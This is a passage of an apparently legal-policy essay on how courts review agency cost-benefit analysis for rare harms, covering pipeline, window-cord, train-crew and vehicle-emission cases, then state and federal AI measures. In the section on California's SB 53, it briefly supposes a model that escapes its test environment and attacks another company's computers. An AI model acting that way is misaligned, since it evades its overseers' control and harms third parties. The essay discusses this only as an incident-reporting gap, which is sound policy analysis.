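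PHMSA issued the rule in 2022 and also applied it to some gathering pipelines, which collect gas or oil from wells, mostly in rural areas. Two industry associations challenged that part of the rule in *GPA Midstream Association v. United States Department of Transportation* (2023). Judge Douglas Ginsburg, who had written the *Business Roundtable* opinion twelve years earlier, ruled for them.

PHMSA said nothing about the costs or benefits for gathering lines when it proposed the rule. The expert committees therefore had no data on them and recommended leaving those lines for later. PHMSA included them anyway, and its final analysis assumed that its data on transmission lines also applied to gathering lines. It defended the assumption by arguing that the two kinds of line posed similar risks. Ginsburg replied that a similar risk does not mean a similar cost. By PHMSA's own estimate, the equipment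 cost twice as much if the operator had to replace a manual valve rather than upgrade one that already had a motor, and PHMSA had conceded that operators of gathering lines might have fewer suitable valves in place.

The silence in the proposal was enough of an error to decide the case, but Ginsburg also examined the benefits, none of which PHMSA had quantified. PHMSA explained that it had no "detailed projection of avoided incidents", and he answered that quantifying benefits always requires projections. PHMSA had also admitted that it might be able to estimate the benefits for hazardous-liquid pipelines, but had not done so. He called the lack of numbers "troubling enough", because a reasoned decision would explain why the agency could not reasonably produce them.

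Instead of numbers, PHMSA relied on an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study that modelled how much damage the valves could prevent once a worst-case rupture had occurred. If a stretch of pipe has a 1 in 10,000 chance of rupturing each year, an agency that reports only the damage averted in a rupture overstates the valve's expected yearly benefit by a factor of 10,000. Ginsburg wrote that "a rational analysis" must consider the probability of a rupture as well as the harm. PHMSA could have done so, because it keeps detailed records of pipeline accidents.

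The study posed a worse problem for PHMSA. A gas fire does most of its damage before a valve can shut, and Oak Ridge found no net safety benefit for gas pipelines unless the valve closed within ten minutes of the break. The rule allowed 30 minutes, counted from when the operator identified the rupture. This flaw is unrelated to how often pipelines burst, and engineers can model how well a safeguard works once a disaster begins even if nobody knows how often it will be needed.

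The court vacated the rule only for gathering lines. The requirement for transmission lines, the type that exploded in San Bruno, remained in effect because the associations had not challenged it.

Of the decisions on rare harm, this one comes closest to requiring numbers. GPA Midstream, one of the associations that sued, calls it the first successful challenge to a PHMSA cost-benefit analysis. But Ginsburg allowed an agency to explain why it could not quantify a benefit. PHMSA's explanation failed partly because the agency had accident records to work from. The CFTC had no such records when the same court excused it from measuring "the immeasurable". An agency regulating a kind of disaster with no past record would have a better explanation than PHMSA's, but would need to give it in the proposed rule so that people could comment on it.

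### Pipeline repairs and window cords

PHMSA lost again over a second rule from 2022, on the inspection and repair of gas pipelines. S&P Global also traces this rule largely to San Bruno. The industry supported most of the rule but challenged five of its standards, and the D.C. Circuit vacated four of them in *Interstate Natural Gas Association of America v. PHMSA* (2024) because of how the agency had treated cost.

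One standard required operators to immediately repair certain pipes with thinning metal along a welded seam. PHMSA said this would cost nothing extra because an industry code already required the repairs. But the code covered pipes welded with low-frequency current, while the new standard also covered those welded with high-frequency current.

Another standard set when operators had to repair cracks immediately. Operators already had to repair a pipe immediately if it was likely to fail at 110% or less of its maximum permitted pressure, and PHMSA had proposed to keep that threshold. In the final rule, PHMSA raised the threshold for cracks to 125%, which meant more repairs, but did not estimate their cost.

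For some dents, operators could put off repairs if they estimated how long the pipe would last and checked it again well before then. PHMSA made them divide the expected life by five, so a dent likely to cause a failure in ten years needed another check within two. The industry had suggested dividing by two, which would have given operators five years. PHMSA cited a publication that recommended a figure between two and five, but the agency did not discuss what its choice would cost.

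The fourth standard dealt with gas that corrodes pipes from the inside. Here PHMSA had a record of the harm, with nearly 150 incidents and $200 million of damage over twelve years. But it said in one place that the standard would add no costs and in another that it might add costs that were hard to determine. The court could not tell which was the agency's view.

The court upheld the fifth standard, on how many places an operator must dig to look for a certain kind of cracking. PHMSA had conceded that it expected no measurable reduction in risk from this standard on its own, and estimated almost no extra cost. The ruling is of little help in determining how much analysis the law requires, because the industry had challenged only a change of wording that turned out to make no difference. The court also left open how far PHMSA may combine the costs and benefits of related standards instead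 of justifying each one separately. This question matters for rare disasters because several safeguards may work only in combination.

PHMSA later reopened the subject of repairs. INGAA, AGA and GPA Midstream responded to an early notice from the agency in *Comments in Response to "Repair Criteria for Hazardous Liquid and Gas Transmission Pipelines"* (2025).

The Consumer Product Safety Commission offered far better numbers when it tried to remove long cords, which can strangle young children, from custom-made window blinds and shades. It counted at least 209 fatal and near-fatal cases between 2009 and 2021, or about sixteen a year, and valued the rule's benefits at about $23 million. Its statute requires the benefits to "bear a reasonable relationship" to the costs. The manufacturers sued, and the D.C. Circuit vacated the entire rule in *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. Consumer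 Product Safety Commission* (2023).

The commission had not published the reports behind its 209 cases, so outsiders could not check them. It had estimated the cost by adding a percentage to average prices from two large retailers' catalogues. Those catalogues listed almost only ready-made products, and the commission acknowledged that custom ones cost more on average. The judges also found an arithmetic error in a table, which gave 54.4% of 134,867 as zero. The commission allowed the industry only 180 days to comply. At least 401 commenters had called that unworkable, and its own staff had advised that a delay would reduce the benefits very little, but the commission relied on the one manufacturer that thought 180 days was more than enough.

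The judges were much more lenient about the evidence of harm. In 123 of the 209 cases, the commission did not know whether the blind was custom-made. The manufacturers objected to its assumption that custom products, which made up only 20% of window coverings in use, were involved in over 40% of accidents. The court rejected the objection, writing that agencies must sometimes guess when they face serious uncertainty. It also accepted without further proof that a blind with no cord cannot strangle a child.

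In the same opinion, the D.C. Circuit said that the consumer safety law's "substantial evidence" standard means the same as ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious review. The Fifth Circuit treated those words as a stricter test when it struck down the asbestos ban, so an analysis that the D.C. Circuit would accept could fail in the Fifth Circuit.

In the pipeline and window-cord cases, most of the errors that defeated the rules concerned costs or procedure. PHMSA could have found out which welds the industry code covered, and the commission could have used the right prices. Uncertainty about the harm mattered only in the valve case, where the court faulted PHMSA for making no estimate, not for making an uncertain one.

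### Two-person train crews

In July 2013 a train carrying crude oil derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The explosions and fires killed 47 people and forced 2,000 from their homes. The train had a crew of one. Canadian investigators could not establish whether a second crew member would have prevented the accident, but the derailment led the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) to study whether American trains should have crews of at least two.

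The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) proposed a rule requiring two-person train crews in 2016 and withdrew it in 2019, because its accident data did not show that one-person crews were less safe. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, vacated the withdrawal in 2021, partly because the FRA had not addressed the safety concerns that most commenters raised. The FRA issued a new rule in 2024 that requires two people on most trains but lets smaller railroads keep many existing one-person operations. A large railroad can switch to one person if it persuades the FRA that this would be at least as safe.

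The FRA estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years. It did not quantify most of the benefits, but it gave reasons for expecting them. Some freight trains had grown to nearly three miles long, and the rate of accidents caused by human error had risen by more than 40% between 2013 and 2022. Research reports described how much work a crew shares, and railway workers described accidents that a second person had averted. One former engineer recalled that when a child on the track did not respond to the horn or the bell, his conductor ran out onto the front of the engine to warn the child.

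Railroads and their trade groups challenged the rule in five appeals courts, and a random draw sent all the cases to the Eleventh Circuit. A new administration defended its predecessor's rule, and in August 2026 the court upheld it by two votes to one in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration*.

The railroads argued mainly that the statute lets the FRA issue safety rules only "as necessary", so the agency needed evidence that this rule was essential. Judge Robin Rosenbaum, writing for the majority, read the phrase as letting the agency decide when to regulate. She relied on another provision that tells the FRA to treat safety as its highest priority.

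The railroads also cited the benzene case. Rosenbaum distinguished it because the government had conceded there that OSHA's statute required a comparison of costs and benefits, and because that statute reaches nearly every workplace in the country. In any event, the FRA had found its rule necessary for safety, while OSHA had made no finding of significant risk.

She addressed the lack of data by quoting a sentence Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2009, before he joined the Supreme Court: "An agency need not suffer the flood before building the levee." If the court demanded statistical proof, the FRA would have to wait until enough one-person trains had crashed to provide it. Earlier in 2026, the Eleventh Circuit had written in a case against the SEC that the law does not restrict agencies to acting on "gold-standard quantitative data".

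The railroads argued that *Michigan v. EPA* obliged the FRA to count the wages they would have saved with smaller crews. Rosenbaum answered that *Michigan* depended on the word "appropriate", which the railway statute no longer contains. That answer is weaker than it looks, because the 1970 version did refer to "appropriate" rules. Congress dropped the word in 1994, when it reorganised the transport laws and declared that it was making no change of substance. Rosenbaum also answered, more convincingly, that *Michigan* leaves the agency to decide how to account for cost, and that the railroads had no good evidence that the lost savings were large. In the FRA's 2016 analysis, extra crew members accounted for only $2 million of a cost of $27.7 million.

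The low cost made the rule easier to defend. At $11 million for each death avoided, the 47 deaths at Lac-Mégantic come to $517 million. The rule would justify its estimated cost of $6.6 million if it had about a 1 in 78 chance of preventing one such accident in ten years, even if it prevented nothing else. The majority did not ask for this calculation, which depends on the FRA's cost estimate. That estimate would be far too low if large railroads can rarely win approval for one-person crews. The railroads called the test for approval "virtually impossible to satisfy", but offered the court no proof.

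Judge Elizabeth Branch dissented. By the majority's account, she thought the FRA had not connected the rise in human error to crew size or shown why another crew member would help. Notice & Comment reports that she also thought the agency had not properly explained why it changed its position after 2019. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds "Full Crew" Railroad Regulation, 2-1* criticizes the evidence on similar grounds. Branch had a point about human error, since a general rise in such accidents while most trains had two people on board does not show that one-person trains are more dangerous. The research and the workers' accounts support the rule better than that rise does.

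The railroads had filed in five courts, including the Fifth Circuit, which has been stricter about economic analysis. The random draw among those courts may therefore have affected the result.

### How the cases compare

| Rule and decision | Statute's words | Harm and its record | Numbers the agency offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene limit (1980) | "reasonably necessary or appropriate" | Leukaemia, with little evidence at 10 ppm | Costs, but no estimate of the risk at 10 ppm | Struck down |
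| Changes to nuclear plants (1987, 1989) | "adequate protection" | Reactor accidents, with one partial meltdown in 1979 | None required for adequate protection | 1985 rule vacated, 1988 rule upheld |
| Pipeline valves (2023) | Benefits must "justify" costs | Ruptures, with eight deaths in San Bruno and detailed accident records | Costs based on a different kind of pipeline, no figure for benefits | Vacated for gathering lines |
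| Window cords (2023) | Benefits must "bear a reasonable relationship" to costs | 209 fatal and near-fatal cases in thirteen years | $23 million in benefits, costs based on the wrong prices | Vacated |
| Gas pipeline repairs (2024) | Benefits must "justify" costs | Pipeline failures, including nearly 150 corrosion incidents in twelve years | Costs missing, contradictory or wrongly put at zero | Four of five standards vacated |
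| Train crews (2026) | "as necessary" | Train accidents, with 47 deaths at Lac-Mégantic | $6.6 million in costs, benefits largely unquantified | Upheld |

The wording of the statute predicts these results better than the quality of the agency's figures for the harm. The window-cord rule failed even though it had a count of past cases and a dollar value for its benefits, while the train-crew rule survived without a firm count or a dollar value for the accidents it would prevent. Judges checked the costs line by line and found errors where Congress required the benefits to justify the costs, or at least bear a reasonable relationship to them, but they accepted a reasoned prediction where Congress put safety first.

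No court in these cases struck down a rule because the agency's honest estimate of a rare harm was uncertain. OSHA made no finding about the risk at 10 ppm, and PHMSA did not quantify the benefits of the valves it required. The product safety commission guessed at the share of accidents that custom blinds caused, and the court let the guess stand.

Courts give agencies the benefit of the doubt on rare harm, but no hard case has tested this yet. Each of these dangers had already injured or killed someone, or at least caused a serious accident. The one rule that survived on largely unquantified benefits was cheap by the agency's estimate, and railroads could apply for exemptions. None of the decisions concerns an expensive rule against an unprecedented disaster under a statute that requires the benefits to justify the costs.

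## Whether court scrutiny of economic analysis makes better rules

The pipeline and window-cord rules failed mostly because the agencies made avoidable mistakes about cost. Masur and Posner argue that courts are right to demand adequate analysis. Their case depends partly on the prediction that an agency will take more care over its figures, and issue better rules, if it expects a judge to check them. Critics predict that agencies will mostly take longer, or give up, as the EPA gave up banning chemicals after it lost the asbestos case.

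Researchers have tested parts of both predictions by counting court decisions and grading agencies' analyses. Since 2025 the government has also used cost arguments to repeal rules, which tests whether the demand for good analysis works for repeals too.

### What judges find when they look

Cecot and Viscusi (2015), in *Judicial Review of Agency Benefit-Cost Analysis*, searched a legal database and found 38 appeals-court decisions from 1985 to 2013 that reviewed an agency's cost-benefit analysis. More than half were about the EPA or the Department of Transportation. The judges accepted the analysis in full in almost 60% of the cases. In the rest they criticised at least part of it, usually because the agency had left out an important cost or benefit, made assumptions that the evidence contradicted, or not disclosed its methods.

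Cecot and Viscusi conclude that judges can follow the economics, even though judges say they are not experts. One of their examples is a Food and Drug Administration rule that put graphic warnings on cigarette packets. The agency estimated that the warnings would cut the smoking rate by 0.088 percentage points, and it could not statistically rule out no effect. The D.C. Circuit struck down the rule in 2012 for lack of evidence that it would reduce smoking. Sunstein and Vermeule thought the judges had rejected the kind of inference that experts are there to make. Cecot and Viscusi reply that the judges read the statistics correctly. They are right about that, but this was a free-speech case, in which the government has to prove more than in an ordinary challenge to a safety rule.

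Judges can also make an analysis worse. When the government protects the habitat of an endangered species, it must estimate the economic effects. In 2001 the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, told the Fish and Wildlife Service to include costs that would have arisen anyway because the species was already on the protected list. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit rejected that approach and let the agency count only the costs added by protecting the habitat. The Ninth Circuit was right as a matter of economics, and its approach matches what Judge Ginsburg demanded of the SEC in *Business Roundtable*.

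Little evidence suggests that judges use economic analysis mainly to help industry. In 2017, Bull and Ellig extended the review of cases and found that courts rejected the challenge to the agency's analysis 57% of the time. Among decisions against an agency, 56% suggested that it had regulated too little and 44% too much. In 1985, for example, the D.C. Circuit faulted the Department of Energy for deciding that efficiency standards for eight kinds of household appliance weren't worth having. Two years later, the First Circuit faulted the EPA for passing over cheap extra protections that its own analysis had identified.

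These counts are limited, as Cecot and Viscusi acknowledge, because courts see only the rules that somebody challenges. Executive agencies issue about 30 rules a year with some form of cost-benefit analysis, and the sample contains little more than one decision a year. People sue over rules that cost them a lot or look easy to defeat, so the 40% may overstate how often analyses are flawed. The figure may also be too low, since nobody has a reason to challenge a poor analysis of a rule that everyone affected likes. Court decisions also don't show whether the rule that eventually followed was any better.

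### Whether agencies do better work afterwards

In *Statutory Rulemaking Considerations and Judicial Review of Regulatory Impact Analysis*, Bull and Ellig (2019) examined whether court review changes what agencies do. They used 130 economically significant rules that executive agencies proposed between 2008 and 2013, whether or not anyone had sued over them. Trained readers at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre that helped fund the study, had graded the analysis behind each rule from 0 to 5 on several points, such as how well it estimated costs and whether it considered alternatives.

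Bull and Ellig then asked whether an appeals court had previously examined the agency's economic analysis for a similar rule. Where a court had done so, the agency analyzed costs and benefits more thoroughly and better explained how the balance between them had affected its decision. Where the court's examination had been detailed, the agency also analyzed alternatives better. These differences remained after controlling for the agency, the wording of the statute and many features of the rule. But agencies did no better at showing that the problem they wanted to solve existed.

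The wording of the statute also mattered. When the EPA set air quality standards, for which it may not consider cost, it analysed costs less thoroughly than usual and benefits more thoroughly. Agencies seem to put more effort into the analysis they expect someone to check.

Bull and Ellig warn that the correlation may not be causal, because courts and agencies may both be responding to a demanding statute. A more basic problem is that the grades measure the quality of the analysis, not the quality of the rule. An agency can choose a rule first and then write a thorough analysis to defend it, and several scholars believe this is common.

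Their reading of 33 appeals-court opinions also shows how hard it is for an agency to predict what a judge will want. Courts were consistently strict only where Congress had listed the costs and benefits to consider or told the agency how to choose among its options. But 23 of the 33 cases involved vaguer instructions, and review in those cases ranged from a close audit to almost none. In a lenient 1985 case, the Fourth Circuit upheld EPA limits on pollution from can factories although a manufacturer had offered evidence that the true cost was 350 times the agency's estimate. An agency that can't predict how strict the court will be has less reason to match its effort to what the law requires.

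The SEC is the best-known example of an agency that changed its economic analysis after court scrutiny. Ellig treats three court cases as a natural experiment. After those cases, the SEC reorganised to give its economists more say over rules, and its analyses improved measurably. Members of Congress were also pressing it to make these changes, so the courts may not be the only cause. Even with better analyses, the SEC has lost cases in the Fifth and Eleventh Circuits since 2023.

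A better analysis might still help an agency win in court. In *Regulatory Impact Analysis and Litigation Risk*, Carrigan, Ellig and Xie followed 126 of the rules proposed between 2008 and 2013 and found that courts had struck down at least part of 23. Each extra point on a 20-point scale of analysis quality was associated with a 3.7 percentage point lower chance of losing part of the rule, but only when the agency had explained how it used its analysis.

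An agency with a very poor analysis, scoring 5 or less out of 20, was more likely to lose in court if it explained how the analysis had shaped its decision. Its lawyers might sensibly advise it to leave out the explanation, yet supporters of court review want agencies to base decisions on their analysis and say so. Agencies gave an explanation for only 53 of the 126 rules.

The statistics behind this finding are fragile. The main calculation uses 25 explanatory variables to account for only 23 defeats, although Carrigan and colleagues report similar results without the control variables. They count defeats on any ground, even those unrelated to cost, and treat a rule that nobody challenged like one that survived a challenge. The study therefore can't establish that judges read the analyses and were persuaded by the good ones.

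### Whether fear of lawsuits slows agencies down

Court review can take years, as it did for the limits on truck drivers' working hours. The D.C. Circuit rejected a new version of the limits in 2004 because Congress had required the agency to consider drivers' health and it had not. The court found fault again in 2007 and did not approve the agency's regulations until 2013. Congress kept the version rejected in 2004 in force while the agency first tried to repair it, but Congress seldom does that. Usually, as Cecot and Viscusi point out, the situation before the new rule returns until the agency corrects its analysis, even if that situation is worse.

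Since the early 1990s, legal scholars have argued that such experiences cause "ossification", meaning that agencies make fewer rules and make them more slowly. Researchers who have measured the pace of rulemaking have mostly not found this. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined how many federal rules agencies issued and how fast, and did not find the predicted slowdown. Carrigan and colleagues suggest that time spent on a good analysis may save time later, because the rule is less likely to fail in court.

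But one of the Yackees' main studies covers the years 1950 to 1990, before the asbestos decision, the SEC's defeats and *Michigan v. EPA*. Studies of this kind also cover procedures in general, and economic review is only one of them. Above all, they can't include rules that an agency never proposed because it expected to lose in court. The EPA's retreat from chemical bans wouldn't show up in a measure of how quickly the government finishes the rules it starts.

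Agencies behave as if analysis slows them down. When Congress relaxed the Consumer Product Safety Commission's duty to compare costs with benefits, the commission stopped comparing them because it expected to issue rules faster. A researcher who interviewed 25 senior federal agency officials heard that good analysis helps an agency win a lawsuit but does little to prevent one. Most thought the decision to sue depended on how expensive and controversial a rule was.

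The harm a delay does depends on the rule. The rule in the earlier example costs $50 million a year and would prevent an accident that does $100 billion of damage. If the accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, a ten-year delay loses $500 million in expected net benefits. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the same delay saves $400 million. For a disaster that has never happened, perhaps nobody knows which probability is closer to the truth, so the evidence on delay can't settle whether strict review is worthwhile for such disasters.

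Together, the studies support a modest version of Masur and Posner's prediction. Court review probably makes agencies write more thorough analyses. No study has measured whether the rules themselves do more good, and the loss from rules that agencies never attempted remains unknown.

### Cost as a reason for repeal

President Trump's February 2025 order brought the SEC and other independent agencies under OIRA's review. It covers the Federal Reserve's supervision of banks but exempts its decisions on monetary policy. Rules from these agencies now get their first outside economic review in the White House rather than in court.

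OIRA may catch errors that would otherwise reach a judge. But its staff work for the president, and a president who has promised to repeal a rule may not want them to find fault with the figures that support the repeal. Cecot and Viscusi credit courts with catching mistakes that OIRA misses by accident or out of "political expediency".

On 9 April 2025 the president sent agencies a memorandum on repealing unlawful regulations. He directed them to test their existing rules against ten Supreme Court decisions, including *Michigan v. EPA*. He also told them to repeal plainly unlawful rules without notice and comment where they had "good cause", an exception the Administrative Procedure Act allows when the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest.

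*Michigan* interpreted one phrase in one statute, so it is a narrower basis for repeal than the memorandum implies. Its reasoning also applies to repeals, because if every disadvantage of regulating is a cost, the benefits people lose when a rule is repealed are a cost too. An agency that cites *Michigan* to repeal a rule but ignores those benefits makes the same mistake that the EPA lost for. Skipping notice and comment makes that mistake more likely, because the people who would lose the benefits get no chance to describe them.

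### The repeal of the vehicle standards

The largest repeal so far concerns greenhouse gases from cars and trucks. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to limit vehicle emissions that contribute to air pollution that endangers public health or welfare. In 2009 the EPA formally concluded that greenhouse gases do so, a conclusion known as the endangerment finding. In February 2026 it revoked the finding and all the vehicle greenhouse-gas standards that depended on it.

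Officials claimed that repealing the vehicle emission standards would save Americans over $1.3 trillion. According to McDonald (2026), in *EPA’s Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory ‘Savings’*, that figure leaves out every benefit of the standards, and one of the EPA's calculations suggests that the repeal could cost billions. St. John (2026), in *Trump administration relied on flawed logic to justify scrapping vehicle emission rules*, cites a smaller estimate from the EPA's economic analysis of $600 billion to $790 billion in savings over the coming decades.

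*Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in August 2026 by Resources for the Future, an environmental economics research organisation, compares the EPA's assumptions with those the agency used for the same standards in 2024.

| What changed since 2024 | The EPA's reason | Standard practice? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of fuel prices | Conditions have changed | Yes |
| No federal subsidies for plug-in cars | Congress repealed them | Yes |
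| Only the first 2.5 years of fuel savings count | Drivers dislike the technology, which cancels out most later savings | No |
| Climate damage does not count | The effect on temperature is smaller than the uncertainty about it | No |
| Local air pollution does not count | Much the same as for climate | No |

Suppose a more efficient engine adds $2,000 to a car's price and saves $400 of fuel a year for ten years. The buyer saves $4,000 on fuel and comes out $2,000 ahead. If an analyst counts only the first two and a half years, the fuel savings are $1,000 and the buyer appears to lose $1,000. Resources for the Future estimates that the EPA counted about a quarter of fuel savings, as in this example.

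Its economists then ran their own model of the car market, which predicts what manufacturers charge, which cars people buy, how much they drive and when they scrap old vehicles. They compared a future with the standards to one without them, using the economic outlook and policies of February 2026 in both. They included climate damage and used the model to estimate the effect on car buyers. They estimated that the repeal would cause a loss of at least $700 billion by 2050, while the EPA had claimed a gain of up to $1 trillion.

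That estimate covers cars and other light vehicles but not heavy trucks. It leaves out local air pollution and assumes that manufacturers won't make cars less efficient than they were in 2025, so the loss could be larger. In November Resources for the Future estimated that extra air pollution from repealing standards for light vehicles and power plants would add about $780 billion in harm. That sum can't simply be added to the $700 billion, because part of it comes from the power plants.

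Other economists reached a similar result. A paper in *Science* in August identified errors in how the EPA accounted for fuel savings, the price of technology and mileage. St. John reports that correcting these errors eliminates the gains the EPA claimed. Knowledge at Wharton's *The True Cost of Scrapping Vehicle Emissions Standards* (2026) presents an analysis, featuring the economist Arthur van Benthem, in which correcting the EPA's assumptions and accounting turns its projected gain into a net loss of $670 billion.

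### The case for the EPA's figures

The EPA was right to update its forecasts, because a 2024 analysis that still assumed subsidies for electric cars would have been out of date. The Eleventh Circuit had similarly faulted the SEC for relying on an old analysis. Lower fuel prices make efficient cars less valuable, but the new forecasts do not include the effects of the war with Iran.

The EPA's doubts about fuel savings also have a basis in earlier work by economists, including Viscusi, who had criticised previous efficiency rules for assuming that buyers act irrationally. If an efficient engine saves a buyer twice what it costs, manufacturers should be able to sell it without a government order. If they can't, either buyers are overlooking the savings or they dislike something about the cars that the analyst has not measured, such as weaker acceleration or the trouble of charging. An agency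 that counted all the fuel savings and none of these drawbacks would overstate the benefits.

But the doubts do not justify the cut-off unless the EPA has evidence that drivers dislike the technology enough to cancel out roughly three-quarters of the savings. Resources for the Future says the agency misread the research on this. Its own model estimates buyers' preferences instead of assuming them, and the estimated loss is still large.

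The argument about climate is weaker still. Small changes add up, and uncertainty about the size of a harm doesn't make it zero, even though one country's vehicle standards change global temperature very little and estimates of the resulting damage vary widely. The Ninth Circuit rejected a similar argument in 2008, after NHTSA, the highway safety agency, set fuel-economy standards for light trucks without putting a money value on lower carbon emissions. NHTSA cited disagreement among scientists, but the judges held that the value was "certainly not zero". FSOC also declined to put a figure on an uncertain benefit in its 2026 proposal, but it described the benefit and weighed it.

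The law professor Dan Farber is harsher, calling the claimed savings "a house of cards" in *Phantom Deregulatory Savings* and arguing in *Regulatory Blind Spots* that agencies are overlooking key benefits of the rules they roll back. The EPA did at least publish its assumptions, which let other economists find the errors within months. A repeal with no analysis would have been much harder to criticise.

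### What the lawsuits could decide

Opponents have sued over the repeal of the endangerment finding, and the D.C. Circuit hears such challenges under the Clean Air Act. The economic analysis may play only a small part in the case, because the EPA maintains that the Act gives it no power to regulate vehicles to address global climate change. If the judges agree, they can uphold the repeal without reviewing that analysis, since even a very beneficial standard is unlawful if Congress never authorised it.

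If the judges disagree, the finding and the standards raise different questions. Whether greenhouse gases endanger health or welfare does not depend on the price of engines. Cost matters at the next step, where the Act requires the EPA to give "appropriate consideration to the cost of compliance" in deciding how soon manufacturers must comply. A claim of large savings might therefore support weaker standards, but not the withdrawal of the finding. To win on economic grounds, the challengers would have to persuade the court that the EPA relied on its savings estimate and that it could not reasonably leave out so many of the standards' benefits.

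A second lawsuit raises the economics more directly. Public Citizen's *Coalition Sues Trump Administration Over Rule Making Cars Less Fuel Efficient* announces a challenge to the fuel-economy rule of September 2026. Congress requires these standards to be the "maximum feasible" and tells the government to consider "economic practicability" and the country's need to conserve energy. A judge can hardly decide whether a weaker standard is the maximum feasible without asking whether the government counted fuel savings fairly. The challengers can cite the 2008 decision on light trucks, which applied the same statute. Neither lawsuit appears to have produced a ruling on the economics by early December 2026.

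In both cases the government must meet the same test as if it were adding a rule. The Administrative Procedure Act defines rulemaking to include "repealing a rule", and in *State Farm* the Supreme Court refused to treat a repeal as leniently as a decision not to regulate in the first place. An agency may change its mind after an election, and the Court held in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) that the agency need not prove the new policy better than the old one. But it must explain itself more fully when the new policy rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings. The EPA counted a lifetime of fuel savings in 2024 and two and a half years in 2026, so it must explain a contradiction of that kind.

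Courts have good reason to treat repeals and rules alike. A repeal can also cause deaths or cost money, and the officials who want it are just as tempted to count only the effects that favor it. In 1992 the D.C. Circuit sent back fuel-economy standards because NHTSA had not seriously considered whether smaller cars would lead to more deaths in crashes. Courts can likewise demand an honest count of the harm from weak standards.

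Strict court review tends to preserve whatever rules are already in place, because it slows an agency that wants to add a safeguard and makes existing safeguards harder to remove. It does little about dangers that no agency has tried to regulate, because courts rarely order an agency to start regulating.

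## Which AI measures a court could test for cost

A court can test an agency's economic analysis only if the agency has made a decision that judges can review. Few of the measures American governments have taken so far against the dangers of frontier AI meet that condition. State legislatures passed some themselves, and the Commerce Department imposed others through export controls, which Congress has largely shielded from the courts. The bills now before Congress would give judges more to review, but they differ considerably in what a judge could ask about cost.

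### State laws and state regulations

California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, and requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. A court can't strike down either law for lacking a cost-benefit analysis, because the Administrative Procedure Act covers only federal agencies and a legislature doesn't have to give reasons for its laws. When someone challenges an ordinary economic law under the Constitution, the judge asks only whether it has a conceivable rational basis. The Supreme Court held in *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993) that "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data" is enough.

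One constitutional argument does involve cost. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a state law that burdens trade between states is invalid if the burden is "clearly excessive" in relation to the local benefits. Developers sell the same model across the country, so they could argue that one state's requirements bind them everywhere. But the Supreme Court rejected such a challenge to California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). Several justices doubted that judges can weigh burdens and benefits that are so different in kind. A law that mostly requires disclosure would be even harder to challenge.

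The position changes if a state agency writes regulations. LawAI, a legal think tank, proposes letting California's emergency office add new kinds of reportable incident to SB 53 by regulation, in a document published alongside its paper *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Three of the law's four existing kinds require physical harm to have happened already, so a developer may not have to report a model that escapes its test environment and attacks another company's computers. Under the proposal, the office could respond to new dangers without waiting for the legislature, but it would have to assess the economic impact of each addition, and a court could review that assessment.

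The California Privacy Protection Agency has already had to assess the cost of its rules on automated decisions. The rules cover businesses that use software to make important decisions about people, for example on jobs or loans, and require some businesses to do risk assessments and cybersecurity audits. California requires an especially detailed economic assessment of any regulation with an impact of more than $50 million in a year. In 2024 the agency estimated that the rules would cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year. Business groups and Governor Gavin Newsom objected. In May 2025 the agency narrowed the rules, mainly to software that replaces human judgement or comes close to it, and dropped its proposals on targeted advertising. Its first-year estimate fell to about $1.2 billion, and the rules took effect in January 2026.

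The estimate fell by about two-thirds mostly because the agency decided to require less. Opponents could campaign against the published figure, and it affected the rules before any judge had reviewed it. The lower estimate doesn't show that the narrower rules are better, since people also lost some of the protection in the original proposal.

California judges check these assessments for omissions more than for accuracy. In *Western States Petroleum Association v. Board of Equalization* (2013), the state's Supreme Court struck down a rule that changed how counties value oil refineries for property tax. It found that the tax board had the power to make the rule but had not properly assessed what it would cost the industry. The court also said that a dispute over the exact accuracy of an estimate is not enough to invalidate a regulation. In *John R. Lawson Rock & Oil v. State Air Resources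 Board* (2018), an appeals court faulted the state's air regulator for giving some truck owners more time to meet emission limits without assessing the effect on competitors who had already paid to comply.

California's requirement is almost the reverse of the one in *Michigan v. EPA*. A California agency has to estimate the economic effects of its rule, but it doesn't have to show that the benefits are worth the cost. An agency regulating frontier AI under such a law would need decent estimates of what developers would spend, but it could describe the catastrophe it hoped to prevent in words rather than figures.

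### Export controls and blacklists

In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI diffusion rule. It required licences to export advanced AI chips to much of the world and, for the first time, to export the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most powerful closed models. Chip makers complained that they would lose foreign customers. In May, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

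No court could have struck down the rule for poor economic analysis. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions for court review. A company can still claim that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers, but neither claim requires the department to justify the rule's cost. The Administrative Procedure Act itself exempts rules involving "a military or foreign affairs function" from notice and comment, but that exemption alone would still let a judge review whether a rule was arbitrary.

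In 2026 the department used export controls against a single model, Anthropic's Fable. According to LawAI, the controls in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public entirely, and amounted to a de facto licensing regime for frontier AI. They affected Anthropic much as a designation would have, but Anthropic could not have used the cost argument that won MetLife its case.

The Pentagon has also blacklisted Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the company was in court fighting its listing as a supply chain risk. One of the statutes on military suppliers lets officials exclude a firm only if "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". A judge applying those words can ask about alternatives, as the Supreme Court did with airbags, without comparing costs and benefits. But these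 statutes concern what the government buys, so a ruling under them would offer little guidance on a designation meant to protect the public.

### The FRONTIER Act

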